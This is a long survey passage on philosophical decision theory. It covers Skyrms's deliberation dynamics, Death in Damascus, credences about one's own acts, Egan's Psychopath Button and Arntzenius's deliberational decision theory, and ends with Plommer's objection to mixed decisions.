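In Pacuit's terminology, an equilibrium is strongly stable if deliberation that starts anywhere near it converges to it. The equilibrium in Death in Damascus is strongly stable for a cautious deliberator and unstable for a hasty one, even though they agree on the utilities, Death's reliability and the equilibrium value of 0.449. An online simulator, *Deliberation Dynamics* (wo 2008), includes Death in Damascus as an example, with the advice to increase k if the run doesn't reach an equilibrium.

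There are two standard ways to avoid the problem. One is to treat deliberation as continuous. In Huttegger's version, the agent's credence in an act rises at a rate proportional to the act's advantage over the alternative. The man's credence in fleeing can't jump over 0.449, because its rate of change falls to zero as it approaches that value. The other way is to keep separate rounds but make the steps shrink over time. Armendt reports that continuous rules that seek the good are guaranteed to converge in Death in Damascus, and that rules with separate rounds are too if they have plausible properties such as shrinking steps.

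Skyrms later studied a rule with this kind of dampening, based on Rudolf Carnap's work on induction. Each round counts as a trial whose result is the act with the highest expected utility. After N trials, the credence in an act that has come out best n times is (n + 1) / (N + m), where m is the number of acts. Skyrms used the rule for players predicting each other, but one can also apply it to the man's credence in fleeing. That credence starts at 1/2, then goes to 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. He still changes his mind, but each new trial has less weight relative to the earlier ones, so the swings shrink and his credence settles around 0.449.

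Causal decision theory doesn't determine how cautious an agent should be, since k is neither a belief nor a desire. A defender of the model could take slow, continuous deliberation as the ideal and treat endless switching as a defect in how some agents deliberate. That seems reasonable for an idealised agent with unlimited time, but for someone who has to leave by morning, how long deliberation takes matters as well as where it ends. In *Chaos and the Explanatory Significance of Equilibrium*, Skyrms himself argued that how much an equilibrium explains depends on the underlying dynamics.

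### The Darwin rule

The other main rule in Skyrms's book comes from evolutionary game theory, where types that do better than the population average become more common. Applied to deliberation, it multiplies each act credence by the ratio of the act's score to the status quo:

P'(A) = P(A) × CU(A) / SQ.

Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, calls this "Bayesian dynamics" because the formula resembles Bayes's theorem, which multiplies the credence in a hypothesis by how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, and then rescales. The deliberator has no ordinary evidence here, only the results of her calculation. Skyrms assumed that she should treat an act's score as if it measured how strongly those results support the hypothesis that she will perform the act.

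The Darwin rule requires non-negative utilities, since negative ones could produce negative credences. In Damascus one can add 1 to every outcome, which leaves the differences between acts unchanged. Starting from a credence of 0.2 in fleeing, fleeing then scores 7.94 against a status quo of 4.036, so the new credence is 0.2 × 7.94 / 4.036 = 0.393. The next values are 0.442, 0.448 and 0.449. This is much faster than the Nash rule with k = 50, but the speed depends on the number added. If one added 100 to every outcome, the ratios would all be close to 1 and the man's credences would change very slowly. The choice of a zero point for utility therefore acts something like an index of caution in the Darwin rule.

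The two rules differ in how they treat certainty. If the man is sure that he will stay, fleeing scores 8.9 and staying 0.1, and the Nash rule with k = 50 raises his credence in fleeing from 0 to 0.15. The Darwin rule multiplies his current credence, so it leaves 0 at 0. It therefore seeks the good only among acts to which the agent already gives some credence. According to Harper, Skyrms counted this in its favour, since Bayesian updating never revives a possibility that has credence 0. On this view, someone who is certain what she will do has no need to deliberate. But a man who is certain that he will stay seems to have good reason to reconsider if he can see that fleeing would be much better. It is safer to use the Darwin rule only for agents who start out undecided.

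The rules also differ when several acts fall below the status quo. The Nash rule gives each of them a covetability of 0 and shrinks their credences in the same proportion, however bad they are. Under the Darwin rule, worse acts lose credence faster.

Harper objects that the Darwin rule keeps an agent deliberating when she has nothing left to learn. Suppose one act is worth 1 and another 0.5, and nothing she learns about her own choice could affect these values. If she starts with even credences, the rule doubles her odds on the better act each round, so after eight rounds they are 256 to 1, still short of certainty. Skyrms argued that she should move gradually because deliberation might provide new information. When it can't, she should just choose the better act, and Harper thinks a model of rational deliberation needs a rule for taking such shortcuts.

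### What stays fixed when act credences move

Jeffrey conditioning is one natural way to revise credences in states when credences in acts change. Joyce calls it "free" updating and contrasts it with "constrained" updating, in which the agent holds fixed her credence in each act given each state and lets the rest vary.

In the Damascus case, the two methods end at slightly different credences in fleeing. If the man starts with a credence of 0.2 in fleeing and Death is 99% reliable, his credence that he will flee is 0.198 / 0.206 = 0.961 given that the book says Aleppo, and 0.002 / 0.794 = 0.0025 given that it says Damascus. A free deliberator keeps the 99% reliability fixed and lets these two conditional credences change. A constrained deliberator keeps the two conditional credences fixed. For both, staying and fleeing tie when the credence that the book says Damascus is 0.55. At that point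 the constrained deliberator's credence in fleeing is 0.45 × 0.961 + 0.55 × 0.0025 = 0.434, and the free deliberator's is 0.449.

Joyce connects the choice between free and constrained updating to different views of free will. A free deliberator regards her inclinations as unrestricted by the background facts, and treats a change in them as information about herself. A constrained deliberator thinks her act is partly an effect of those facts, and sees no reason to think she is an exception to the statistics. Joyce leans towards constrained updating for a case in which a brain lesion influences people's choices, but admits he has no principled argument against free updating. Most of the literature follows Skyrms in using Jeffrey conditioning. Arntzenius recommends it as the natural method but doesn't make it part of the definition of a rational deliberator.

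### Why an equilibrium exists

A deliberational equilibrium is a set of credences that the agent's own revision rule leaves unchanged. The man in Damascus must have one if his revised credence in fleeing varies continuously with his current credence. On a graph with the current credence along the bottom and the revised credence up the side, the two are equal along the diagonal. The revised credence is never below 0 or above 1, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and that point is an equilibrium.

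With any finite number of acts and states, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, as Arntzenius explains. The possible sets of credences form a finite-dimensional space. It is convex, because every point on the line between two possible sets of credences is also a possible set, and compact, because it is bounded and includes its edges. By Brouwer's theorem, any continuous map from such a space to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. The agent's rule is such a map if small changes in her current credences never produce sudden jumps in her revised ones. The Nash rule with Jeffrey conditioning meets this condition.

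If the rule seeks the good, no act can score higher than the status quo at equilibrium, because the rule would have to raise the agent's total credence in any such acts. The status quo is the average of the acts' scores, weighted by her credences, so every act with positive credence must score exactly that much. Conversely, if no act scores higher than the status quo, the rule can't raise any credence, so it can't change any of them. All rules that seek the good therefore have the same equilibria, whatever their speed. In Damascus the only equilibrium is at 0.449, where staying and fleeing both score 4.5. The man is then in the same position as if he had chosen Harper's ratifiable coin toss, except that the probabilities are his own credences rather than a coin's chances.

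Brouwer's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that the agent will reach it. Harper's claim that a rule that seeks the good "will lead to" an equilibrium is therefore too strong: the Nash rule with k = 1 seeks the good but never settles in Damascus. The theorem also requires continuity. Arntzenius acknowledges that there may be no equilibrium if a predictor reacts abruptly to the agent's credences, and Schwarz adds that the existence proof works for Skyrms's way of modelling indecision but not for all others.

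### Several deliberators

In a game, the states that matter to each player include what the other players do. Pacuit works through a small example in which Ann chooses Up or Down and Bob chooses Left or Right. The table lists Ann's payoff first.

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: Up | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: Down | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Ann and Bob both start with credence 0.2 in Up and 0.4 in Left. For Ann, Up scores 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and Down scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so she leans towards Up. With k = 10, the Nash rule raises the credence in Up to 0.213. For Bob, Left scores 0.2 and Right scores 1.6, so the credence in Left falls to 0.379. Each player knows the other's starting credences and rule, so each can repeat the other's calculation and adopt the result. Skyrms called this updating by emulation.

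As the calculation continues, Ann keeps moving slowly towards Up while Bob moves quickly towards Right. After four rounds, the credence in Left has dropped below 1/3, the point where Down becomes better for Ann. She then starts moving towards Down, and the two approach Down and Right. Choosing Up at the start because it scored highest would have been a mistake, since Bob was always going to end up at Right.

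Down and Right together form a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. (A strategy may be a mixture of acts.) Skyrms proved that this is no accident. The joint deliberational equilibria of several players are exactly the Nash equilibria of their game, under the following conditions:

- all the players start with the same credences about what everyone will do
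- according to these credences, the players' acts are independent of each other
- each player's rule seeks the good, and everyone knows everyone's rule
- each player updates her credences about the others by emulating them
- all of this is common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

When all the players are at rest, every act to which Ann gives positive credence is best for her, given her credences about Bob. Because they share their credences, those are also Bob's credences about himself. So the mixture that describes Ann is a best reply to the mixture that describes Bob, and vice versa.

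Without shared credences, deliberation can end at a pair of acts that is not a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Ann is sure that she will choose Up and Bob will choose Left, while Bob is sure that Ann will choose Down and he will choose Right. Given these beliefs, neither has any reason to change, so they end up at Up and Right, where both get nothing. Independence is also needed, because a Nash equilibrium consists of a separate mixture for each player, and credences that correlate the players' acts don't divide into separate mixtures.

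These are strong assumptions, as Arntzenius says, and emulation doesn't fit well with how the man in Damascus updates. His credences about Death change because his own act is evidence about the prediction, whereas Ann's credences about Bob change because she works out what Bob is thinking. Harper shows with an example that emulation isn't Jeffrey conditioning on one's own acts. In one round of a game, a player's credence that she will defy a threat rises from 0.545 to 0.624, and her credence that her opponent will back down rises from 0.692 to 0.782. If she had got the second change from the first by Jeffrey conditioning, her credence that he will back down, given that she defies him, would have to be about 1.2. Since no credence can exceed 1, the model needs a different account of what players learn in games.

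Harper also doubts that dynamic deliberators always find the rational solution. In a game due to David Kreps and Robert Wilson, the first player can stop at once, which gives both players 1, or continue by choosing L or R. If she continues, the second player chooses l or r, knowing that she continued but not which she chose.

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| L | 3, 1 | −2, 0 |
| R | 2, 0 | −1, 1 |

If both players begin with equal credences in all their options, stopping scores 1 for the first player, and L and R score 0.5 each. Her credence in stopping rises, while her credences in L and R stay equal to each other. The second player is indifferent between l and r, so that player's credences don't change. They converge on stopping, which is a Nash equilibrium, and each gets 1.

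Harper thinks Skyrms's deliberators should do better. The second player's best reply to R is r, which would leave the first player with −1 when she could have had 1 by stopping, so she can't rationally plan to choose R. If the game continues, the second player should infer that she chose L and answer with l. Knowing this, the first player should choose L and get 3. Skyrms's deliberators miss this argument because they start from equal credences and only adjust them. One could reply that rational players would start from different credences, but then most of their reasoning happens before the deliberation begins.

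### Can a deliberator predict her own choice?

The model assumes that an agent has credences about what she will do while she is still making up her mind. She has no such credences in Leonard Savage's framework, which is still standard in economics. As Huttegger explains, credences in that framework apply to states of the world, and acts are what the agent chooses between. Jeffrey's theory treats acts as propositions like any others, so she can have credences about them too.

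In 1977 Wolfgang Spohn argued that no adequate theory of decision should contain an agent's credences in the acts she is deciding between. One reason he gave was that they are useless. To choose well, she needs to know how good her options are, and a credence about which one she will take doesn't help with that. His other reason concerned the common view that an agent's credence in something shows in the odds at which she will bet on it. For example, a bet that wins you $3 if it rains and loses you $1 if it doesn't is worth taking only if your credence in rain is above 1/4.

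Bets on one's own acts don't work this way. Suppose Clara prefers tea to coffee, and would need at least $2 to have coffee instead. If a bet wins her $3 for having coffee, she should take it and have coffee. It makes no difference whether she would lose $1 or $1,000 by having tea, because she can make sure she doesn't have it. If the bet wins her only $1, she should turn it down, however little she stands to lose. Her decision depends on the size of the prize and not on the odds, so it doesn't reveal any credence that she will have coffee.

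Isaac Levi agreed about betting and added an argument about control. He thought that an act is an option only if the agent regards it as a serious possibility that she will do it. Suppose she is certain that she will choose rationally and can work out which act is best. She is then certain that she won't choose any of the others, so they are no longer options for her. A theory of rational choice would have nothing left to rule out. Levi concluded that an agent can't deliberate about an act and predict it at the same time, and summed this up in the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction.

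Joyce replied in 2002 that the argument from betting depends on a faulty view of how to measure belief. Offering Clara $3 to have coffee gives her a new reason to have it, so her response shows what she would do with that incentive but doesn't reveal what she believed before the offer. Joyce also argued that an agent needs beliefs about her own decisions to act deliberately. Drawing on Elizabeth Anscombe and David Velleman, he suggested that these beliefs are self-fulfilling, since becoming convinced that one will do something is part of how one comes to do it. This helps with Levi's worry about control, because an agent may be confident that she will stay and still regard the matter as up to her if her confidence comes from her own decision and would change with it.

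In the same year Włodek Rabinowicz concluded that neither the argument from betting nor the claim that act credences are useless shows that deliberation excludes self-prediction. Alan Hájek rejected a longer list of arguments for Levi's slogan in "Deliberation Welcomes Prediction" (2016). Yang Liu and Huw Price responded in 2019 that the slogan has a defensible core, but that some of the disagreement arises because the two sides use their terms differently.

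Death in Damascus challenges the claim that act credences are useless. If the man has no credence about where he will go, his conditional credences allow any credence between 0.01 and 0.99 that the book lists Damascus, and the ranking of his acts reverses at 0.55. So unless something else fixes his credence about the book, causal decision theory can't rank staying and fleeing. Mary has a dominant act, so lacking act credences would not affect her ranking. Spohn and Levi could accept that the theory gives no ranking in Damascus, so the case doesn't refute them. But a causal decision theorist who wants a ranking there has a use for act credences.

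In 2002 Joyce held that causal decision theory doesn't force agents to predict their own acts, and that their beliefs about those acts play no part in justifying what they do. His 2009 talk gave act credences a larger role, since an agent may need them to work out what her acts are likely to cause. Joyce says that during deliberation they are predictions of what she will do, and that at equilibrium they also measure how strongly she is motivated towards each act. A follower of Levi might accept the second reading and say that act credences only ever measured inclination. But the man can learn about Death's appointment book from his inclination only if he takes it as a sign of where he will be tomorrow.

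## Arntzenius's case against foreseeable regret (2007–2008)

In Death in Damascus neither city is safe, and it is hard to say where the man should go. Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2005), published in the *Philosophical Review* in 2007, presented similar cases in which one option is safe and the other looks reckless. In May 2007 Arntzenius posted a version of *No Regrets* online, in which he uses one of Egan's cases to make a different objection to causal decision theory and then tries to repair the theory.

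### Egan's Psychopath Button

Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them, but he would far rather live alongside psychopaths than die. He is quite confident that only a psychopath would press it.

Pressing the button wouldn't turn Paul into a psychopath. He either is one already or he isn't, and causal decision theory weights these two causal states by his present credences. He thinks he probably isn't one, so the theory recommends pressing. Egan thinks pressing is plainly irrational, because if Paul presses, he should expect to die.

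Egan's argument has the same form as one that persuaded many philosophers, including Egan, to accept causal decision theory. Evidential decision theory advises against smoking in the case where a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Abstaining in that case is irrational, and a correct theory never recommends an irrational act, so evidential decision theory is incorrect. Egan runs the same argument against causal decision theory, with pressing the button as the irrational act. He thinks causal decision theory gets the smoking case right and the button case wrong for the same reason. The agent holds her credences in the causal states fixed while she compares her options, so she ignores what choosing an option would reveal about which state she is in.

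Egan also objects to the policy behind the recommendation. Causal decision theory is meant to make precise the advice to do what you expect will bring about the best results. But an agent who holds her credences fixed may choose an act that she should confidently expect, if she chooses it, to turn out worse than the alternative. Egan allows that this can be reasonable when the act has a small chance of a good enough outcome, but Paul's chance of a world without psychopaths isn't worth the risk.

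The problem is starker in cases involving time travel or an infallible oracle. Suppose you own a time machine and want to save a document that was lost when the library of Alexandria burned. You could smuggle it out before the fire or try to prevent the fire. You have good equipment and able helpers, so while you are undecided you may be confident that you would prevent the fire if you tried. But you know that the fire happened, so any attempt to prevent it will fail. Egan thinks causal decision theory can still recommend the attempt. Similarly, if an infallible oracle predicts that a rabid dog will bite you, you should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes, but there is no point in poisoning your neighbours' dogs.

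Egan reports that nearly everyone agrees with him about whether Paul should press the button, though some people don't share his view of a companion case called Murder Lesion. *Egan and Agents* describes informal polls of philosophers without training in decision theory, which strongly supported his verdict. It also turns Lewis's comparison against him, arguing that Paul would be behaving like an ostrich if he ignored the news that pressing would bring. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, finds the counterexamples compelling and proposes a new theory to accommodate them, whereas Egan had none to offer.

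Other philosophers deny that the cases are a special problem. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't already refute causal decision theory, Egan's cases don't either. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* concludes that the theory needs no modification. Ahmed's comparison is somewhat persuasive, because causal decision theorists already accept that the right act can be bad news, as taking both boxes is for Mary about what is in box A.

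Paul's case differs from Mary's because he will think that not pressing is better if he decides to press, whereas Mary still thinks that taking both boxes is better if she decides to take both. Arntzenius has no strong intuitions about whether Paul should press, and can see why a causal decision theorist would say that he should. He objects instead that Paul can foresee regretting the decision.

### The maxim and Desire Reflection

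Arntzenius names his central principle after Edith Piaf, who sang "Non, je ne regrette rien". According to Piaf's maxim, a rational person can't foresee that she will regret her decisions. To make this more precise, he starts from a principle about belief that he takes from Bas van Fraassen. Suppose you know that tomorrow's forecast will leave you either 80% or 20% confident that it will rain at the weekend, and you think the two equally likely. Then you should be 50% confident now. In general, your credence in X at an earlier time 1 should equal the credence you expect, on average, to have in X at a later time 2:

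Cr₁(X) = E₁[Cr₂(X)].

Arntzenius calls this Belief Reflection. Desire Reflection is the corresponding principle for how strongly you want X, all things considered:

Des₁(X) = E₁[Des₂(X)].

The principle allows tastes to change. You may like bananas more than oranges today and know that tomorrow you will like oranges more. But it rules out wanting a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning you will want an orange for that same lunch. Some philosophers doubt that one can compare the strength of desires at different times, so Arntzenius requires only that some permissible way of scaling your desires at each time makes the equation true.

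His first argument is that someone who violates the principle risks falling victim to a money pump, a series of trades that loses them money for nothing. Suppose a stand outside your door will give you orange juice every morning unless you change your order. Today you would pay 10 cents to have coffee instead in two days, but you know that tomorrow you will be willing to pay 10 cents to switch back to juice. The seller can charge you for both changes, leaving you with your original order and 20 cents poorer.

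Arntzenius admits that the argument isn't conclusive, because if you can see the second switch coming, you can refuse to pay for the first. He still finds such reversals deeply worrying, and compares them to preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone with those preferences can also escape a money pump by turning down the first trade, but most people would still think something was wrong with the preferences.

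For the rest of his case he needs only a weaker principle, Weak Desire Reflection, which forbids violations that result merely from conditionalising on new evidence. He supports it with another argument, which compares your future self to a friend who starts with your credences and utilities and then learns something more. The friend can't tell you what he has learned, but he can advise you what to do, and you should surely follow his advice. If your future self differs from you only in having more evidence, you should trust her assessment of your options for the same reason. Your present desires should therefore match the average of the desires you expect her to have.

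The argument is appealing for ordinary decisions, but it may not persuade an evidential decision theorist. A friend who had looked inside Mary's boxes would advise her to take both, whatever he had seen. Someone who thinks Mary should take only box A already believes she should ignore this predictable advice, since people who follow it usually find box A empty.

### Mary looks into the boxes

Arntzenius changes Newcomb's problem slightly to show that evidential decision theory violates the weak principle. Mary now types her choice into a computer, then sees what is in the boxes. An hour after she types her choice, the game-master reads it and gives her the contents of whatever she chose. The table shows her evidential expected utilities before and after she looks.

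| | Take A alone | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| Before she looks | 9 | 2 |
| She sees that A is empty | 0 | 1 |
| She sees $10 in A | 10 | 11 |

Before she looks, she values taking A alone 7 units more than taking both. After she looks, she will value taking both 1 unit more than taking A alone, whatever she sees, and she knows this in advance. No choice of scale can reconcile her earlier and later desires, because her ranking of the two options is certain to reverse.

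The later scores make sense only if Mary still gives some credence to each act, so Arntzenius supposes that she doesn't fully trust her memory of what she typed. In another version, Rosie, who shares a bank account with Mary, makes the choice, and Mary doesn't know what it will be. Before seeing the boxes, Mary hopes Rosie will take A alone, and after seeing them she is bound to hope Rosie will take both.

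The reversal comes from the weights in the evidential formula. Suppose Mary thinks she is equally likely to type either choice. Her credence that she will see $10 is then 0.5, so she expects her later score for taking A alone to be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Her present score for it is 9, because she calculates that score using her credence that A holds $10 given that she takes it alone, which is 0.9. More generally, if I stands for the pieces of information she might receive, then

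- her present conditional credence in an outcome is Σ Cr(I | A) × Cr(O | A and I)
- the average of her later ones is Σ Cr(I) × Cr(O | A and I).

These differ whenever the act is evidence about what she is going to learn, unless the differences happen to cancel out.

Arntzenius answers the objection that it is pointless to calculate the expected utility of a choice already made. He replies that the formula still applies, and that there can be cases where the information arrives before the act. A baseball example that he uses for another purpose appears to be such a case. Mary repeatedly makes one of Harry's two bets, and the Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. Without further news, evidential decision theory favours the Yankees bet. But just before each bet, a perfect predictor announces whether Mary will win it. If she hears that she will win, the expected utilities are 1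 for the Yankees bet and 2 for the Red Sox bet. If she hears that she will lose, they are −2 and −1. So she bets on the Red Sox every time and loses an average of 70 cents a game.

Arntzenius uses this example against the complaint that causal decision theorists end up poorer than evidential ones. He says a causal decision theorist would ignore the announcements, keep betting on the Yankees and make an average of 70 cents. In a footnote, he assumes that this bettor has no credences about which bet he will make. Without that assumption, if the bettor hears that he will lose, leaning towards either team is evidence that it will lose, so each bet looks worse the more he leans towards it, as in Damascus. The assumption also fits badly with Arntzenius's own theory, which is about the credences an agent should have in her acts.

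### Why causal expected utility passes the test

In Newcomb's problem, a causal state and an act together fix the outcome. If box A holds $10, taking both boxes yields $11, whatever Mary learns. New evidence can change only her credences in the two states. Belief Reflection says that the average of her later credences in each state must equal her present credence in it. Causal expected utility weights each act's fixed values by these credences, so the average of an act's later expected utilities must also equal its present expected utility.

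One can check this with Mary's numbers. If she thinks her two choices are equally likely, her credence that A holds $10 is 0.5, and the causal scores are 5 for taking A alone and 6 for taking both. After she looks, the scores will be either 0 and 1 or 10 and 11, which average 5 for A alone and 6 for both.

When a state and an act fix only the chances of the outcomes, Arntzenius relies on the Principal Principle, which says that an agent who knows the chance of something should have a matching credence in it. Suppose a state and an act give a 70% chance of a prize, whatever else was true of the world before the act. An agent who knows this should have credence 0.7 in the prize, given the state and the act, and nothing she learns about the world before she acts should change that. So the expected utility of the act in each state stays fixed, and the proof still works. Joyce's version of the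 theory also passes, as long as the agent's way of imaging on an act doesn't change when she gets new information.

Passing the test doesn't show that a theory is good. Savage's formula passes for the same reason, even if Harry uses it with the states "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet" and backs the wrong team. Weak Desire Reflection therefore counts against evidential decision theory but gives causal decision theory little support.

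### Johnny's regret

In Arntzenius's version of the button case, the agent is called Johnny, and he has the following utilities.

| | Johnny is a psychopath | Johnny is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Push | −100 | 10 |
| Don't push | 0 | 0 |

His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01. Given that he pushes the button it is 0.9, and given that he doesn't push it is 0. The causal expected utility of not pushing is always 0, while that of pushing depends on how far Johnny has got in making up his mind:

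- before he decides: 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9
- once he has decided to push: 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89
- once he has decided not to push: 0 × (−100) + 1 × 10 = 10.

(Arntzenius prints −80 instead of −89, which doesn't affect his argument.) Whether Johnny decides to push or not to push, he will wish he had decided the opposite, and he can work this out beforehand. Either decision therefore violates Piaf's maxim.

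Yet Arntzenius has just proved that causal decision theory satisfies Weak Desire Reflection, and he introduces Desire Reflection as a version of the maxim. This can seem contradictory because he uses two separate ideas of regret, as Plommer (2015) points out in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*. Johnny's numbers show how the two ideas differ.

Johnny's credences imply a credence about what he will do. If x is his credence that he will push, his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9x, and this equals 0.01 only if x = 1/90. He therefore starts out almost certain that he won't push. Now consider what he expects to think of pushing once he has learned his own decision. With credence 1/90 he will give it −89, and with credence 89/90 he will give it 10. The average is

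(1/90) × (−89) + (89/90) × 10 = 8.9,

exactly its present score. Not pushing scores 0 in every case, so its average is right as well. Johnny satisfies Weak Desire Reflection perfectly.

Desire Reflection compares an act's present score with the average of its later scores over everything the agent might learn. That average doesn't show that pushing looks terrible if Johnny has decided to push and attractive if he has decided against it. Piaf's maxim compares the chosen act with the alternative after each particular decision. Desire Reflection can therefore detect a reversal that will happen whatever the agent learns, like Mary's, but not Johnny's, because the act he comes to prefer depends on the one he has chosen.

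For a decision about a single act, the maxim amounts to Harper's ratifiability requirement. Neither of Johnny's acts is ratifiable, so the maxim rules out both.

An evidential decision theorist in Johnny's place may avoid foreseeable regret. She scores pushing at −89 and not pushing at 0 from the start, so she doesn't push. These scores don't change if she learns nothing from her decision except what she will do, and her credences conditional on pushing remain well defined. Arntzenius notes that she can still regret her decision if deliberation changes those conditional credences. Jeffrey's defence of the evidential theory in Newcomb's problem relied on this possibility.

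### Deliberational decision theory

To satisfy the maxim in Johnny's case, Arntzenius changes what counts as a decision. When Johnny finds that pushing scores higher, he only raises his credence that he will push. This raises his credence that he is a psychopath, and he then recalculates. Arntzenius describes the rest of his paper as little more than an exposition of Skyrms's work.

The process can stop when pushing and not pushing score the same. If c is Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath, pushing scores −100c + 10(1 − c) = 10 − 110c, which equals the score of 0 for not pushing when c = 1/11. Since c = 0.9x, where x is his credence that he will push, x must be 10/99, or about 0.101. Arntzenius prints slightly different figures, 10/110 for pushing and 9/110 for being a psychopath. At those credences pushing still scores 1, so under his own rule Johnny would continue the process.

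According to Arntzenius's deliberational decision theory, a rational person ends her deliberation with her act credences in equilibrium. The theory comes in two versions:

- in deliberational causal decision theory, the agent's rule for revising her credences seeks the good as causal expected utility measures it
- in deliberational evidential decision theory, the rule does the same with evidential expected utility.

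Arntzenius favours the causal version.

Arntzenius proposes that an ideally rational person is in equilibrium all along, since it would be odd for such a person to begin with the wrong credences and then correct them. The step-by-step model is only a "crutch" for seeing that equilibria exist, not a process that a rational person must actually go through. On this view Johnny is already less than ideally rational when the story begins, because his credence of 0.01 that he is a psychopath commits him to a credence of 1/90 that he will push, which isn't an equilibrium. Schwarz similarly sees an easily overlooked connection between rational choice and rational credence in the button case.

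Arntzenius's most unusual proposal concerns what a mixed decision is. For Harper, the man in Damascus chooses a mixed act by tossing a coin to decide where to go. Arntzenius objects that people rarely have a suitable chance device, and certainly don't have one in their brains. Even if Johnny had a device with a dial for setting the chance of pushing, each setting would be a further act he could perform, so he would face a different decision, with infinitely many options instead of two.

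Arntzenius instead identifies a mixed decision with an agent's credences in her acts at the end of rational deliberation. Johnny's mixed decision is his being about 10% confident that he will push. Making it gives him no new evidence about what he will do, because it already consists of his beliefs about that. Both acts still score 0, and he has no reason to wish he had decided differently. This is how the theory is meant to satisfy Piaf's maxim.

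### What becomes of the act

A drawback of Arntzenius's view is that decision theory no longer evaluates acts as rational or irrational, or even as better or worse than one another. It only determines which credences an agent should have in her acts. Arntzenius calls this "odd, to say the least" and admits that he isn't entirely convinced by his own view. He accepts it because it solves the problem of instability and keeps the link that Skyrms found between deliberation and game theory.

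This is a serious drawback for someone in Johnny's position, who wants to know whether to push the button. The theory specifies only how confident he should be that he will. Suppose two people in his situation both reach a credence of 10/99 that they will push, and then one pushes and the other doesn't. The theory provides no grounds for criticizing either, so it supports neither Egan's verdict that pushing is irrational nor the opposite verdict. One could add a rule that an act is permissible if the agent gives it some credence at equilibrium, but then pushing would be permissible, which Egan's readers found very hard to accept.

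It is also unclear why these credences would be accurate. If 99 people exactly like Johnny were all in equilibrium, their credences would match what happens only if about ten of them pushed. But pushing and not pushing both score 0, so nothing in the theory makes ten of them push rather than none or all 99. A chance device would explain the match, because it would make about a tenth of them push. Without one, they might all refrain. Someone like them who learned that they had all refrained would have good evidence that he would too, so he should lower his credence in pushing. Pushing would then start to look attractive again.

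Arntzenius could answer that a credence in one's own act partly expresses the agent's inclinations, and so isn't an ordinary prediction. He also points out that treating the probabilities in mixed decisions as credences was not new, citing work by the game theorists Robert Aumann and Ariel Rubinstein, though he acknowledges that it was controversial. But the case depends on what pushing would show about Johnny, and if his credence in pushing only expressed an inclination, it is unclear why it should be such good evidence that he is a psychopath.

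### Plommer's objection

If Johnny eventually finds himself pushing the button, he becomes confident that he is a psychopath, the score of pushing falls to −89, and regret returns. Plommer regards this as a serious objection and credits Wedgwood with pursuing it. Plommer himself objects that Johnny has reason to regret the mixed decision even before he starts to carry it out.

Plommer introduces the point with a bet about pets. An animal shelter tosses a coin to decide whether to send you two cats or two dogs, to be called Tom and Tim in either case. You and a friend bet $100 on Tim's species. It is fair to bet either that he is a cat or that he is a dog. Your friend proposes that if Tom turns out to be a cat, you must bet that Tim is a dog, and if Tom is a dog, you must bet that Tim is a cat. You are certain to lose $100, even though each bet is fair on its own. You can't value the arrangement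 by averaging the values of the two bets, because the coin toss determines both which bet you make and whether you win it.

A mixed decision can have the same structure. Suppose a game-show host has foreseen which of two boxes you will open and put $100 in the other. Opening box A also earns you $10, whatever it contains. If you are 55% confident that you will open A, you are 55% confident that the $100 is in B. The causal expected utility is then 0.45 × 100 + 10 = 55 for opening A and 0.55 × 100 = 55 for opening B, so it is also 55 for the mixed decision to open A with probability 0.55. But you are certain that you won't get the $100, since the host has foreseen which box you will open. You can expect only a 55% chance of $10 from the mixed decision, which is worth 5.5.

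The argument depends on what the host can foresee. If he foresees only the probabilities you settle on, and has to randomise when they are 55% and 45%, the mixed decision is worth 55, and you have no reason to regret it. Harper's coin toss helped the man in Damascus because Death couldn't predict how the coin would land. If Death can predict with 99% reliability where the man will end up, whether or not he tosses a coin, the toss is worth 0.551 × 0.1 + 0.449 × (−0.9), or about −0.35, while staying or fleeing without a toss still scores 4.5. A ratifiable mixed act is then no longer guaranteed to exist, because the outcome of the toss in each state is no longer a mixture of the pure outcomes in the same proportions.

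In Johnny's case, too, the evidence comes from the act itself. At equilibrium, his credence that he is a psychopath who will push is 9/99, and his credence that he will push without being a psychopath is 1/99. The mixed decision is therefore worth (9/99) × (−100) + (1/99) × 10, or about −9. Definitely not pushing is worth 0. Definitely pushing is also worth 0, because his credence that he is a psychopath is only 1/11.

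Plommer proves that this happens in every unstable decision with two acts and two states, as long as the agent's credence in each state given each act doesn't depend on which mixed decision she makes. Let M be the decision to do A with probability p and B otherwise. For someone who has decided on M, the scores of M and A are

CU_M(M) = p × CU_A(A) + (1 − p) × CU_B(B)

CU_M(A) = p × CU_A(A) + (1 − p) × CU_B(A).

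The first terms are the same. In an unstable decision, someone who has decided on B prefers A, so CU_B(A) is greater than CU_B(B), and A beats M whenever p is less than 1. By the same reasoning, B beats M whenever p is greater than 0. So neither A, nor B, nor any mixed decision is ratifiable.

Plommer rejects the reply that Johnny might toss a coin, because this would change the case. If something unconnected with Johnny's mental health settles whether he pushes, then his pushing is no evidence that he is a psychopath. That contradicts the stipulation that his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9 given that he pushes and 0 given that he doesn't. A defender of mixed decisions may still think that Johnny would be wise to find a coin, but Arntzenius can't rely on this, since he wanted a solution that works without chance devices.

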